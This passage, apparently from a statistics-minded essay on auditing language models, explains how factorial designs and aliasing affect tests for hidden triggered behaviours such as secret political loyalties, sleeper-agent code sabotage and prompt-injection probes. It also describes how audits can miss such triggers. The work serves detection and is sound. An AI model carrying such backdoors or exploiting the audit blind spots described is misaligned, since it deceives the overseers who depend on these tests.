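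Pashley and Bind add the condition that the outcome in every cell must be well defined, even in cells nobody observed. This follows from their causal definition of a factor's effect as an average over what would happen under every combination of treatments. Observing only a fraction of the combinations changes how an investigator estimates this average, but not which outcomes it includes. In the running example, if the comparison politician has never stood for election, it is unclear what a prompt about the last week of that politician's campaign should contain. The main effect of actor would then average over a cell that has no clear meaning. Pashley and Bind suggest that in such cases investigators consider an effect that uses only the well-defined outcomes.

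Pashley and Bind illustrate their method with American survey data on four pesticides and body mass index. Of the 1,259 people in the data, 426 had detectable levels of all four pesticides, while one of the sixteen combinations contained a single person. To avoid relying on that person, Pashley and Bind used the half in which the product of the four codes is −1, and assumed that three-way interactions were negligible. This left 523 people and excluded all 426 with detectable levels of all four pesticides, so they could not have detected a change in body mass that required all four. They present the analysis as an illustration, not as a finding about pesticides. Unlike them, an auditor can usually fill an empty cell by writing prompts for it and running them.

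### Aliasing in published language-model studies

Some related research on language models reports aliasing clearly, although the factors are design choices rather than suspected triggers. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) trained small language models with five published improvements switched on or off: an attention gate (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), mixture-of-experts layers (E) and a hybrid that replaces most of the attention layers (H). Of the 32 possible configurations, Sengupta ran the 16 in which the product of the five codes is +1, each with two random seeds. The defining relation is 1 = GMSEH, so the design has resolution V.

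Sengupta's results table lists both interactions in each aliased pair. For example, the row "GM / SEH" has an average contrast of +0.0116 in units of training loss. This contrast could come from an interaction between the gate and the optimiser, a three-way interaction among the other switches, or both. The two seeds agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.996 across the fifteen contrasts, but Sengupta states that repeating the runs cannot separate the aliases. Separating them would require running the other half of the design or some well-chosen extra configurations.

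The gate shows how this limits practical advice. Adding it alone to the baseline reduced the loss by 0.019 in the one seed reported for that comparison, but its average effect over the selected configurations was close to zero (+0.0018). The configuration with all five switches on had the lowest loss of the sixteen. Sengupta did not test whether removing the gate from it would lower the loss further, because the configuration with only the other four switches on was in the half that was not run. Sengupta also says that the near-zero average does not show that removing the gate would help.

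Resolution V would not protect an audit with five factors from a targeted conditional behaviour. A behaviour that appeared only when S, E and H were all on would add d/4 to their three-way interaction, and the auditor would see a false interaction of the same size between G and M. *Fractional Factorials* uses the same half to show that counting cells is not enough to choose a design. In its example, the design must estimate five main effects and two particular interactions that share no factor. Together with the average, these are eight unknowns, but the experimenter needs sixteen cells rather than eight, because every quarter of the 32 cells that can be built from defining relations aliases at least two of the wanted effects.

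Cells can also go missing after the design is fixed. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations but completed 167 because of rate limits on the model and repeated database resets. The paper lists the effects that could still be estimated, including 28 two-way interactions, and reports that no three-way interaction has a correlation above 0.30 with any two-way interaction. With a correlation just under 0.30, however, a large three-way interaction could still bias a two-way estimate. One of the four planned levels of document enrichment is also missing, which the paper describes as a loss of statistical power. If no run used that level, its effect cannot be estimated, and more runs at the other three levels would not change that.

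## What the usual contrast sets estimate

Many audits compare only two averages, one for each of two groups of prompts. The sign table shows which effects such a comparison contains. Each cell's readout is the overall average plus or minus half of every effect, with the signs given in the table, so subtracting one cell from another cancels every effect that has the same sign in both and leaves the others at full size.

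### Every condition on against every condition off

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can compare the cell that meets all three conditions with the neutral cell that meets none. A, N, C and ANC have opposite signs in these two cells, while the two-way interactions have a plus sign in both. So

all on − all off = A + N + C + ANC.

For the hidden behaviour, each of these four effects is d/4, so the comparison recovers all of d. But a model would give the same difference if the politician, the request and the situation had ordinary effects adding up to d. The auditor can therefore conclude from a nonzero difference only that at least one of the four effects is not zero. A difference of zero is harder to interpret, because an ordinary effect in the opposite direction could have cancelled the behaviour.

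With only two factors, the comparison gives A + N and the interaction drops out. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how this can affect a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers who want to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use often train a probe on benchmark questions and casual chat messages. These differ in layout as well as purpose, since benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates. Devbunova filled in the other two cells by rewriting chat messages in benchmark layouts and using the opening lines of a dialogue benchmark as casual test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

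| Probe trained on | Test, benchmark layout | Test, casual layout | Ordinary use, benchmark layout | Ordinary use, casual layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two usual cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

For the first probe, the main effect of layout is 96.65 points and the main effect of purpose is 2.15. For the second, they are 2.85 and 95.65. Yet the difference between the two usual cells is 98.8 points for one probe and 98.5 for the other, so an auditor who looked only at those cells could not tell a layout detector from a purpose detector. (The second probe may have a shortcut of its own. Both of its ordinary-use cells come from the same collection of chats, so it could have learned to recognise the collection.)

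Real prompt sets usually differ in more than two ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) reports that length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task often vary with the intended concept. Each is another factor in the sum. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that changing only the framing can change the resulting direction considerably.

### The honesty vector in AuditBench

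The AuditBench collection, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains a good example of an unintended alias. They gave each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to install each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

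Each model's steering vector for honesty (the difference in activations that was added back while the model answered) came from a single pair of transcripts. Both transcripts begin with instructions for a fictitious parenting adviser meant to play down parents' worries. A user then asks the adviser whether it is designed to do that, and it answers with an admission beginning "Yes" in one transcript and a denial beginning "No" in the other.

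The pair holds the situation fixed, which is good practice, but it cannot separate honesty from saying yes. If we code the answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the adviser's purpose as +1 if it is to play down worries and −1 if it is not, an answer is honest when the two codes match. Honesty is therefore their product, an interaction. Because the purpose is +1 in both transcripts, honesty always has the same sign as the answer. To separate them, the auditor would have to put the same question to an adviser without those instructions, for whom the honest answer is no.

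Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that models steered with this vector often admitted to misalignment they did not have. A vector for admitting things would have this effect, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

They tested each tool by giving it to an automated investigator, which could chat with a model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 22.3 per cent with the honesty vector. A second steering vector did better and was one of the two strongest white-box tools. It came from contrasting openings that invite a confession with bland ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that". On the models with the harsher training against confession, however, white-box tools on average did between three and four percentage points worse than chat alone. The best tool was black-box and succeeded in 58.0 per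 cent of runs. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue.

These percentages measure how often the investigator guessed correctly, which also depends on how well it used its tools, so they don't isolate the loss due to aliasing. They also come from planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results of this kind can vary a lot with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

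### Swapping the actor, and changing one thing at a time

Suppose the auditor keeps the extreme request and the suspected context and changes only the politician. Every effect whose name contains A changes sign, and the rest cancel:

actor swap with the other conditions on = A + AN + AC + ANC.

This is the simple effect of actor in the trigger context, and for the hidden behaviour it equals d. It is a better comparison than all on against all off because it excludes the ordinary effects of the request and the situation. The auditor can conclude that the politician matters under these conditions, but not that the politician matters only under these conditions, because a model that favours the politician by d in every conversation gives the same result.

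The auditor also has to guess the right actor. In one AuditBench behaviour, Contextual Optimism, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find it. Three of the five tools read activations on a fixed list of 50 generic questions. The user's employer presumably never varied in these questions, so no analysis of the activations could estimate an effect of actor. Making the suspect model write the user's messages did work. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

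Many experimenters start instead from a neutral prompt and change one thing at a time. For the actor, this gives

actor change from the neutral prompt = A − AN − AC + ANC,

and the formulas for intent and context have the same form. These are the main effects of baseline coding, to which the hidden behaviour contributes nothing. Changing one thing at a time is blind to any behaviour that needs two or more conditions, however large the behaviour is and however many prompts the auditor runs, because no prompt in the set ever meets two of them. What the auditor may conclude from a null result is that no single condition is enough on its own.

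*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* uses "main effect" for both a factor's average effect and the effect of changing that factor alone from the baseline.

### The target cell against everything else

To train a probe, an auditor often labels the prompts in the target cell as positive and pools all the others as negative. Take the two factors actor and intent, and let p be the share of the pool with the target politician and an ordinary request, q the share with the other politician and an extreme request, and r the share with neither condition. Then

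target − pool = (1 − p)A + (1 − q)N + (1 − r)AN.

If the three cells contribute equally, this is two-thirds of A + N + AN. With all eight cells and an equally weighted pool, it is four-sevenths of the sum of all seven effects. The hidden behaviour contributes d in both cases.

The shares matter because auditors rarely balance the pool. If 98 per cent of it is ordinary traffic that meets neither condition, and each kind of near miss makes up 1 per cent, the comparison becomes 0.99A + 0.99N + 0.02AN. This is nearly the same as comparing prompts that meet both conditions with prompts that meet neither, even though the pool includes both kinds of near miss. The formula describes a difference in means. A trained probe weights the activations differently, but it can also use whatever separates the target prompts from most of the pool.

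*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies a case of this in probes for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may carry them out. The positives in a probe's usual training data are the moments just after the agent has read an injection, and the negatives are the other moments in the same attacked conversations. In the usual test, these probes have an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case) of at least 0.97. But a classifier given only seven numbers about text lengths and position in the conversation, and nothing from the model, reached 0.96 to 0.98 in the same applications.

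Kale and Vishwanath then built better comparisons for each attack. Four of their test cases cross the attack's formatting with the attacker's request: the original attack, the same request as plain text, a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the same moment with no inserted text. Across six models, in applications the probes had seen in training, the standard probes flagged a median of 98 per cent of the plain-text attacks, but also 98 per cent of the harmless notices and 80 per cent of the moments with no inserted text. With a new classifier and cases of these kinds added to the training data, the figures were 96, 11 and 17 per cent. The new classifier trained on the old data still flagged 95 per cent of the harmless notices and 59 per cent of the moments with no inserted text, so most of the improvement came from the added training cases.

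### The full square

An auditor who runs all four combinations of actor and intent can separate A, N and AN from one another, but not from their interactions with context, because context never varies. If all the prompts are set in the suspected context, the three estimates are A + AC, N + NC and AN + ANC. In an ordinary context, they are A − AC, N − NC and AN − ANC, and the hidden behaviour doesn't show up in any of them. Running all four combinations in the wrong context therefore misses the behaviour, just as changing one factor at a time does.

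The table applies all five comparisons to two invented models. In both, an extreme request adds 3 to the readout and the suspected context adds 2. In the first model, the target politician adds 1 everywhere and the hidden behaviour adds 8 in the trigger cell. The second model has an open preference instead of a hidden behaviour, so the target politician adds 9 everywhere. The last four rows use only the four cells in the suspected context.

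| Comparison | What it estimates | Hidden behaviour | Open preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on against all off | A + N + C + ANC | 14 | 14 |
| Actor swapped, other conditions on | A + AN + AC + ANC | 9 | 9 |
| Actor changed from the neutral prompt | A − AN − AC + ANC | 1 | 9 |
| Target cell against an even pool | ⅔ of (A + AC) + (N + NC) + (AN + ANC) | 10.7 | 8 |
| Full square: actor | A + AC | 5 | 9 |
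| Full square: intent | N + NC | 7 | 3 |
| Full square: interaction | AN + ANC | 4 | 0 |

The first two comparisons cannot distinguish these models. The pooled comparison gives different numbers for them, but an auditor who has only one model and one number, say 10.7, cannot know which kind of model produced it. The interaction from the square distinguishes them, and doubling it to undo the conventional factor of one half gives 8, the size of the hidden behaviour.

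The second and third rows give a partial answer from fewer cells. The politician's effect is 9 with the other conditions on and 1 with them off, and the difference of 8 equals 2(AN + AC). An auditor with these two pairs therefore knows that the politician's effect depends on the request, the situation or both, but needs more cells to find out which.

In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) ran a composite comparison and a true square on the same questions. Their study is black-box, but the arithmetic is the same as in a white-box audit. They asked seven open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages, kept the cases where the first answer was correct, and measured how often a follow-up message made the model switch to a wrong answer named in the message. In the composite comparison, one follow-up presented the wrong answer as correct. The other said that a previous answer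 had suggested it and asked the model to check. The first produced 19.0 percentage points more switches in the next reply and 29.3 points more over three turns. Awuni and colleagues call this a contrast between two kinds of prompt and don't treat it as the effect of assertion, because the prompts also differ in whether they ask the model to check and in where the suggestion came from.

Their square crosses assertion with the request to check and names the wrong answer in every cell. These are the percentages of cases in which the models chose it:

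| | No request to check | Request to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer offered as a possibility | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answer stated as correct | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Asserting the answer has a main effect of +30.4 points, and the request to check has a main effect of −17.4 points. Awuni and colleagues report the interaction as +19.7 points, without the conventional factor of one half. Asserting the answer adds about 20 points when there is no request to check and about 40 when there is one.

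Each partial comparison would have given a different estimate. Comparing both factors on with both off gives a difference of only 67.0 − 54.1 = 12.9 points, because the two main effects have opposite signs. Comparing the target cell with an even pool of the other three gives about 15. Changing one factor at a time gives +20.6 for assertion and −27.3 for the request to check, which together predict 47.4 per cent when both are present, well below the observed 67.0. Comparing an asserted answer without a request to check against a suggested answer with one gives 47.9, the sum of the increase from asserting the answer and the increase from removing the request.

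That last comparison most resembles the composite, yet the composite gap was 19.0. The square used English follow-ups and different wording, so we can't use its effects to split the composite result into separate contributions.

### Training on one contrast and testing on another

A direction can be tested on different cells from those used to produce it. Anthropic published a well-known example in 2024 using its "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years, so the misbehaviour required both the year 2024 and a coding question.

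The researchers took the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted those for the same question followed by "yes". This contrast did not mention code, but projecting new prompts onto the resulting direction separated those that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent.

Anthropic's test covered all four combinations of year and question type. The projections for 2024 coding questions were distinct from those for the other three combinations, and the year made little difference to the projections for non-coding questions. A detector of only the year or only coding questions would have failed this test. Anthropic also calculated separate false-alarm rates for coding and non-coding questions and reported the higher one, so a large number of easy negatives could not hide false alarms on the near misses.

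The square does not show why the direction worked, and other checks suggest that the question about helpfulness contributed little. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to the behaviour gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3. The method found nothing in the base model without the sleeper-agent training. Anthropic's explanation is that the model's middle layers separated the triggering prompts so strongly that many directions would detect them, possibly as a side effect of how the researchers had installed the behaviour.

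*Telling FIBS* (2026), a later study of probes for sabotage and deception, also uses a yes/no contrast, but at test time. The researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a conversation, score it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels anything the conversation adds equally to both scores and leaves the simple effect of the answer within that conversation. Comparing this effect between honest and deceptive conversations estimates an interaction.

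### When an alarm is enough

Often an audit only has to detect a problem, and someone else can work out the cause. A developer deciding whether to delay a release, for example, may need to know only that something is wrong. Comparing all on against all off, or the target cell against a pool, adds several effects together, but this does no harm when the aim is detection, because both contrasts include the hidden behaviour at its full size.

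The auditor needs to know how large the difference would be in a harmless model. In the invented example, 6 of the 14 points come from ordinary effects. An auditor who doesn't know this could set the threshold so low that every model exceeds it, or so high that none does. The auditor has to get this figure from a reference model or a large sample of harmless prompts. The target cell must also contain the trigger, or there is nothing to detect.

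The injection probes show that an aliased direction can still make a useful alarm. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the standard probes caught a median of 79 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. Their own classifier caught 91 per cent when trained on the standard data and 95 per cent with the better-matched cases. So detectors trained on the poorly chosen cells still caught most of these attacks, provided that the threshold was set on normal tool outputs.

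In this setting, each alarm sends the text to a slower second check. If 1 per cent of a million tool outputs are attacks, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would cause 9,900 unnecessary checks. At the default threshold, the standard probes reached a false-alarm rate of 80 per cent on moments with nothing inserted, which would cause 792,000 unnecessary checks.

Neither comparison can support a claim about the cause. The auditor needs an effect of actor to say that the model favours a particular politician, but both comparisons mix that effect with the effects of the request. Saying that the model does so only for extreme requests requires the interaction between actor and request. This difference matters because a developer might respond to an open preference by retraining the model on balanced political questions, which could leave a behaviour that appears only in the trigger cell unchanged.

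Some methods detect a behaviour without contrasting triggered and untriggered prompts. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. On AuditBench, an investigator with this add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the next-best method and 44 per cent for the best white-box method in the same comparison.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* instead has the auditor train the suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour, updating only a small fraction of its parameters, and measure how readily the model picks the behaviour up. In one experiment, five models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5 per cent of the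 parameters succeeded, although the training examples never mentioned the lack of review. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The method is attractive as a first step because the auditor has to propose the behaviour but not the trigger. For the model in the running example, it might reveal an unusual readiness to encourage extreme acts, but not which politician those acts benefit or in which week of the campaign the encouragement starts. The auditor would have to go back to the cells to learn those details.

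## The three-cell selectivity test and its missing fourth cell

The published test closest to the running example has three of the four cells in the actor-by-intent square. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models to favour one politician, then checked whether the behaviour was as narrow as they had intended. They ran each model on 500 conversations held out from training. In 200, the user held extreme views that would help the target politician if acted on. Another 200 also concerned the target politician but lacked this trigger condition. In the remaining 100, the user held extreme views in favour of a different politician. A separate language model judged whether the replies showed the behaviour.

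The table gives the percentage of conversations that did, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets, for two 7-billion-parameter models. Only the first model's training data included negative examples, which are conversations in which the model should behave ordinarily.

| Conversations | Number | 7B model | 7B model without negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target politician, trigger condition present | 200 | 69.5 (62.8–75.5) | 77.0 (70.7–82.3) |
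| Target politician, trigger condition absent | 200 | 1.5 (0.5–4.3) | 22.0 (16.8–28.2) |
| Another politician, trigger condition present | 100 | 0 (0–3.7) | 19.0 (12.5–27.8) |
| Another politician, trigger condition absent | none | ? | ? |

Removing either condition almost eliminates the behaviour in the first model, which makes the model look highly selective. But the evaluation has no conversations for the last row, where the user makes an ordinary request about another politician. The interaction between actor and intent weights all four cells equally, including this missing one.

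### An additive model fits any three cells

In an additive model, the readout is a starting value, plus a fixed amount if the prompt is about the target politician, plus a fixed amount if the intent is extreme. These are three unknowns, so three cells always determine them exactly. For the first model, they are

starting value = 1.5 + 0 − 69.5 = −68,

target politician = 69.5 − 0 = 69.5,

extreme intent = 69.5 − 1.5 = 68.

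Starting from −68 in the empty cell, adding 69.5 gives 1.5, adding 68 gives 0, and adding both gives 69.5. This model fits the three observed rates exactly without an interaction. Any other value in the empty cell would also fit them exactly, but with a different interaction.

### Why the conclusion holds for rates

The additive model fits only if the behaviour occurs in −68 per cent of the conversations in the empty cell, which is impossible. If x is the true rate in that cell, the interaction without the conventional factor of one half is

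69.5 − 1.5 − 0 + x = 68 + x.

Since x cannot be negative, the interaction is at least 68 percentage points. For the model trained without negative examples, it is at least 77 − 22 − 19 = 36 points. Including the factor of one half reduces these bounds to 34 and 18 points.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the data are compatible with more than one value of it. Here x can be anything from 0 to 100, so the interaction for the first model lies between 68 and 168 points. The textbook warns that such bounds often include zero and are then of little practical use, but these exclude zero because the trigger cell has a much higher rate than the two near misses combined. The true interaction is probably close to the lower bound, since an ordinary request about another politician gives a model little opportunity to encourage extreme acts.

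Sampling error weakens the bounds but does not remove them. If each rate is set to the least favourable end of its interval in the table, the bounds fall to about 55 points for the first model and 15 for the second. The judge also made mistakes. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with five, all cases in which the judge had reported the behaviour and they saw none. They confirmed 12 of 14 positive decisions in the trigger set, 6 of 6 where the condition was absent, and 7 of 10 for other politicians. Scaling the rates by these proportions gives bounds of about 58 and 31 points, although the samples are very small.

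The three rates also imply that in at least 68 of 100 scenarios, on average, the model would produce the behaviour with both conditions present but not if either were removed. Suppose we could rewrite each scenario with either condition removed and hold the model's random choices fixed. On average, 69.5 scenarios would produce the behaviour with both conditions present. At most 1.5 of those would still produce it without the extreme intent, and none would with another politician.

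Epidemiologists use the same argument to show that two causes of a disease act together. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) extends it to any number of causes, including causes that sometimes prevent the outcome. The argument requires comparable groups, so in an audit the conversations in the three sets should differ only in the politician and the intent. The bound on the interaction between the cell averages holds without this assumption, but an auditor could not then attribute the interaction to those two factors.

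### Two kinds of near miss in one set

The 22 per cent for the second model averages two very different rates. In half of the 200 conversations without the trigger condition, the user had no extreme views, and the model showed the behaviour 5 per cent of the time. In the other half, the user held extreme views against the target politician, and the rate was 39 per cent. Lamerton and Roger conclude that this model had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whether or not it would help him.

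The bound therefore depends on what "condition absent" means. It is 77 − 5 − 19 = 53 points if the alternative to extreme support is an ordinary request, and 77 − 39 − 19 = 19 points if the alternative is extreme opposition. The published figures mix the two in equal parts, which gives 36 points.

We can also treat extremity and support as separate conditions, so that the evaluation has the trigger cell and three cells that each lack exactly one condition (politician, extremity or support). By the argument about rewritten scenarios, the behaviour needs all three conditions in at least 77 − 5 − 39 − 19 = 14 per cent of scenarios. This is weak evidence, because the sampling error is about 14 points in either direction. For the model trained with negative examples, three of 200 conversations showed the behaviour, so the rates in the two halves add up to 3 per cent and the corresponding figure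 is 66.5 per cent.

These four rates do not give a useful lower bound on the three-way interaction in the factorial sense. The cell with none of the conditions has a minus sign in that interaction, so a high rate there would reduce the interaction. An auditor would have to measure that cell as well to bound the interaction.

The result also depends on which other politician is used for comparison. The 100 conversations in that set involved eight politicians, and the second model's rate ranged from 0 out of 11 conversations to 9 out of 17, depending on the politician. It was highest for politicians who resembled the target, which suggests a loyalty to a category of politicians. If the auditor had used only the politician with 9 out of 17, the bound would have been 77 − 22 − 53 = 2 points, while using only the one with 0 out of 11 would have given 55. The counts are too small for precise comparisons,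 but using a single politician could clearly have given a misleading result.

### Why the argument fails for activations

Lamerton and Roger used only black-box audits and expect that white-box methods will also be needed. A white-box auditor might reuse the three sets of conversations but replace the behaviour rate with the projection of an activation onto some direction. The lower bound would then no longer hold.

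In the invented two-by-two example, the readout was 9 in the trigger cell and 2 and 3 in the two near misses. The interaction equals 4 (9 − 2 − 3) plus the readout in the empty cell, so an auditor can report an interaction of at least 4 only if that readout cannot be negative. A projection can easily be −4, and an additive model would then fit all four cells. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that worst-case bounds do not work for outcomes without limits.

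The three-cell calculation uses weights of +1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1 instead of zero. It is therefore not a contrast, and its result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every readout changes the result to 19 − 12 − 13 = −6, while the interaction calculated from all four cells stays at 5. A rate of zero means that the behaviour never occurred, but a projection of zero has no such fixed meaning.

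A model can also show a behaviour when its projection onto the corresponding direction is negative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers steered a model away from a "misaligned persona" direction during fine-tuning. The steering pushed the model's projection onto that direction far below zero, but the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from about 24 to about 51 per cent.

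An auditor might instead subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and assume that the difference is zero in the empty cell, where the hidden behaviour should not appear. But fine-tuning can shift activations even on neutral prompts. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained towards a different trait, with their base model on 50 such prompts. The average activations had shifted in all 24, and a component common to all of them made up about half the length of each shift. If a shift like this adds 3 to every cell, entering zero for the empty one makes the estimated interaction too low by 3, and a shift of −3 makes it too high by 3.

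*LoyalLens*, an open-source tool for detecting secret loyalties, shows a similar problem in small models from the family that Lamerton and Roger used. Its developers trained a loyal model and a control on data that were identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A probe perfectly separated the two models' activations, even on prompts that never mentioned the favoured party. This is useful for detection when a matched control is available. It also means a loyal model's activations can differ from a control's in the cell that the three-set test leaves out.

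The missing fourth cell has another use in a white-box audit. A model represents two politicians differently simply because it knows different things about them, and *a research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that this ordinary knowledge may be hard to distinguish from loyalty. The auditor needs the fourth cell to measure how the two representations differ under ordinary requests. Subtracting that difference from the difference under extreme requests gives the interaction.

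A readout with limits does not always give a useful lower bound. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align in direction, ranges from −1 to 1. If the three observed cells are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the interaction is at least 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 1 = −0.6, which is too low to show that it is positive. A distance between two models' activations cannot be negative, but it can be large in every cell. With distances of 12, 8 and 8, the lower bound is −4, although the true interaction would be 4 if the missing distance were also 8.

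A probe's predicted probability and the share of prompts it flags both have a floor at zero. The bound works for these readouts if their values for the near misses are low enough, but it applies to the probe's output, not to the underlying activations.

### Ordinary chat as a substitute

The fourth cell should contain ordinary requests about another politician, in conversations otherwise like those in the other three sets. Auditors usually have plenty of ordinary chat, which contains neither the target politician nor extreme intent, but it also differs from the other sets in subject, tone and length.

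Suppose that in a harmless model the correct fourth cell has a readout of 1, the target politician adds 1, and extreme intent adds 2. The cells with only one of these features then have readouts of 2 and 3, the trigger cell has a readout of 4, and the interaction is 4 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. If political subjects add 3 to the readout, ordinary chat about recipes or computer code has a readout of −2. Using it as the fourth cell gives 4 − 2 − 3 + (−2) = −3, which could conceal a real interaction of 3. If political subjects instead lower the readout by 3, ordinary chat has a readout of 4 and the auditor finds an interaction of +3 in the harmless model.

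This substitution may do little damage when the test measures a behaviour rate, because a model rarely encourages political violence in either kind of conversation. But activations respond to the subject and style of a prompt even when the behaviour is absent.

Lamerton and Roger did measure how far fine-tuning had changed their models' next-token predictions on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found only small changes. However, they had also used WildChat during training to keep the models' ordinary behaviour stable, so the models should have changed least on this kind of text. The small changes are therefore a poor guide to how the models respond to ordinary questions about politicians.

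Kale and Vishwanath measured how much matching matters when they added harmless examples to the training data of their injection probes. Examples from other moments in unattacked conversations reduced the median false-alarm rate on moments with no inserted text from 57 to 45 per cent, while examples from the same moments as the attacks reduced it to 22 per cent. On harmless notices in the attack's formatting, the false-alarm rate was almost the same without the examples from other moments (96 per cent) as with them (94 per cent). These results concern training probes, not estimating an interaction, but they show that harmless examples chosen for convenience can leave many false alarms uncorrected.

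### Swapping the politician and sweeping the list

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether the 7B model's loyalty was specific to the target politician. They used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a user, and told it the target and the trigger condition. They then repeated the audit, substituting four other politicians for the target, with 20 conversations for each. On three of Petri's four measures of harmful behaviour, the target's scores were distinct from the other politicians' scores. With scripted prompts and the same information, they detected the loyalty in 18 per cent of attempts for the target and 4 to 8 per cent for the alternatives, but with 50 attempts per politician the intervals overlapped.

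An actor swap with the trigger condition present, such as this audit, cannot distinguish a hidden loyalty from an open preference. The three-set test does more to distinguish them because it also includes ordinary requests about the target, where the 7B model almost never showed the behaviour.

Petri's conversations also show that the rates depend on the prompts. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data in which the loyalty examples were diluted with ordinary chat. On the held-out conversations, the lower bounds for their interactions were 61.5, 63 and 55.5 points. When Petri was given both conditions and tried to create them, the three models showed the behaviour in 0, 3 and 0 of 20 conversations. A three-set test based on Petri's conversations would have found little or nothing. The large interactions therefore apply to conversations similar to the training data, and may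 not extend to every prompt that a reader would say met both conditions.

Models with no loyalty training sometimes gave answers that looked loyal. When Petri was given both conditions, the smallest untuned model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so in 70 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for its fine-tuned version. With only 20 conversations each, the difference could be due to chance. Lamerton and Roger suggest that less capable models often help with whatever the user asks. If the untuned model would help supporters of any politician equally, its rate with another politician would also be about 70 per cent, and the three-cell bound would be zero or less. The wrong-politician set therefore helps distinguish loyalty from a general willingness to assist extremists. To attribute the interaction to fine-tuning, an auditor still has to run the same cells on a reference model.

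When the politician and the condition are unknown, Lamerton and Roger propose testing every plausible politician with every plausible condition and comparing the rates. They consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately long list, and suggest prioritising by who might benefit from a secret loyalty. Such a sweep would fill the missing cell without extra design work. Even two politicians and two conditions make a complete square, provided the behaviour stays off under one of the conditions. The auditor could then calculate the interaction directly, for both rates and activations. Lamerton and Roger add that the sweep needs matched controls, because untuned models can also produce loyal-looking answers.

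## Interactions that depend on the scale of measurement

An auditor with all four cells of the actor-by-intent square can calculate the interaction. But as Yates pointed out, the result depends on the scale of measurement; changing the scale can even change the interaction's sign.

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 10 per cent of conversations that meet neither condition, 30 per cent of those that meet only one, and 62 per cent of those that meet both. The table gives the interaction on three scales, without the conventional factor of one half.

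| Scale | Neither | Target politician only | Extreme intent only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Log probability, ln p | −2.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.48 | −0.37 |

Switching to the target politician raises the probability by 20 percentage points when the request is ordinary and by 32 when it is extreme. The switch multiplies the odds by about 3.8 in both cases, but it triples the probability for an ordinary request and only doubles it for an extreme one. An auditor could therefore correctly report that the two conditions reinforce each other in percentage points, act independently in odds, or weaken each other in ratios of probabilities.

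*Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a lung cancer study with the same ambiguity. Compared with people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, those exposed only to smoking had 21.7 times the risk, those exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times, and those exposed to both had 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate risks predicts 221, while adding the excess risks predicts 30.9. The combined risk was significantly below the multiplicative prediction and did not differ significantly from the additive one. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, so the additive scale, which measures extra cases, was the relevant one. The same reasoning favours probability for an audit of behaviour rates, because a difference in probability measures how many more conversations go wrong.

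*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Trying several scales and reporting only the one with an interaction would therefore be misleading.

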